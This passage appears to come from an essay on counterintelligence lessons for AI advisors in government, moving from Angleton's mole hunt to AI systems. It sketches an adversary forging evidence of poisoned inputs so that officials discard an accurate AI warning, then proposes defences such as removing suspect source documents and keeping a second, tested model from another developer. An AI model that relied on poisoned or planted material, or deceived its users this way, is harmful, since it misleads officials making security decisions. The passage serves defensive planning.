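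Angleton's staff hunted for the Soviet agent for years and damaged the careers of loyal officers without finding one. Congress later authorised compensation for some of them. By several accounts the hunt also crippled the CIA's recruitment of Soviet sources, because headquarters was likely to treat any volunteer as a plant. Golitsyn was most probably a genuine defector, so Moscow benefited from the hunt without having arranged it. Some former officers think the CIA then overcorrected, which may have helped Aldrich Ames escape arrest for nine years after he began selling the names of its Soviet sources in 1985.

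X could try to produce the same effect on purpose. Suppose an uncorrupted advisor correctly warns of a blockade. X could leak a forged memo in which its agents claim to have planted the reports of crews loading mines. It could also publish crude fakes that it expects investigators to find. If officials then switch the advisor off, X has got rid of the warning without corrupting anything. A staff that has come to rely on the advisor may also have few people left who can do the work by hand.

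Officials can decide in advance what to do when they find planted material. If the advisor stores the documents behind each answer, staff can remove the suspect ones and everything copied from them, then ask the question again. A warning that satellite photographs also support will still hold, and officials should act on it. If the evidence suggests instead that the model's training was manipulated, removing documents will not help, and officials will need a second model from another developer that staff have already tested and know how to use.
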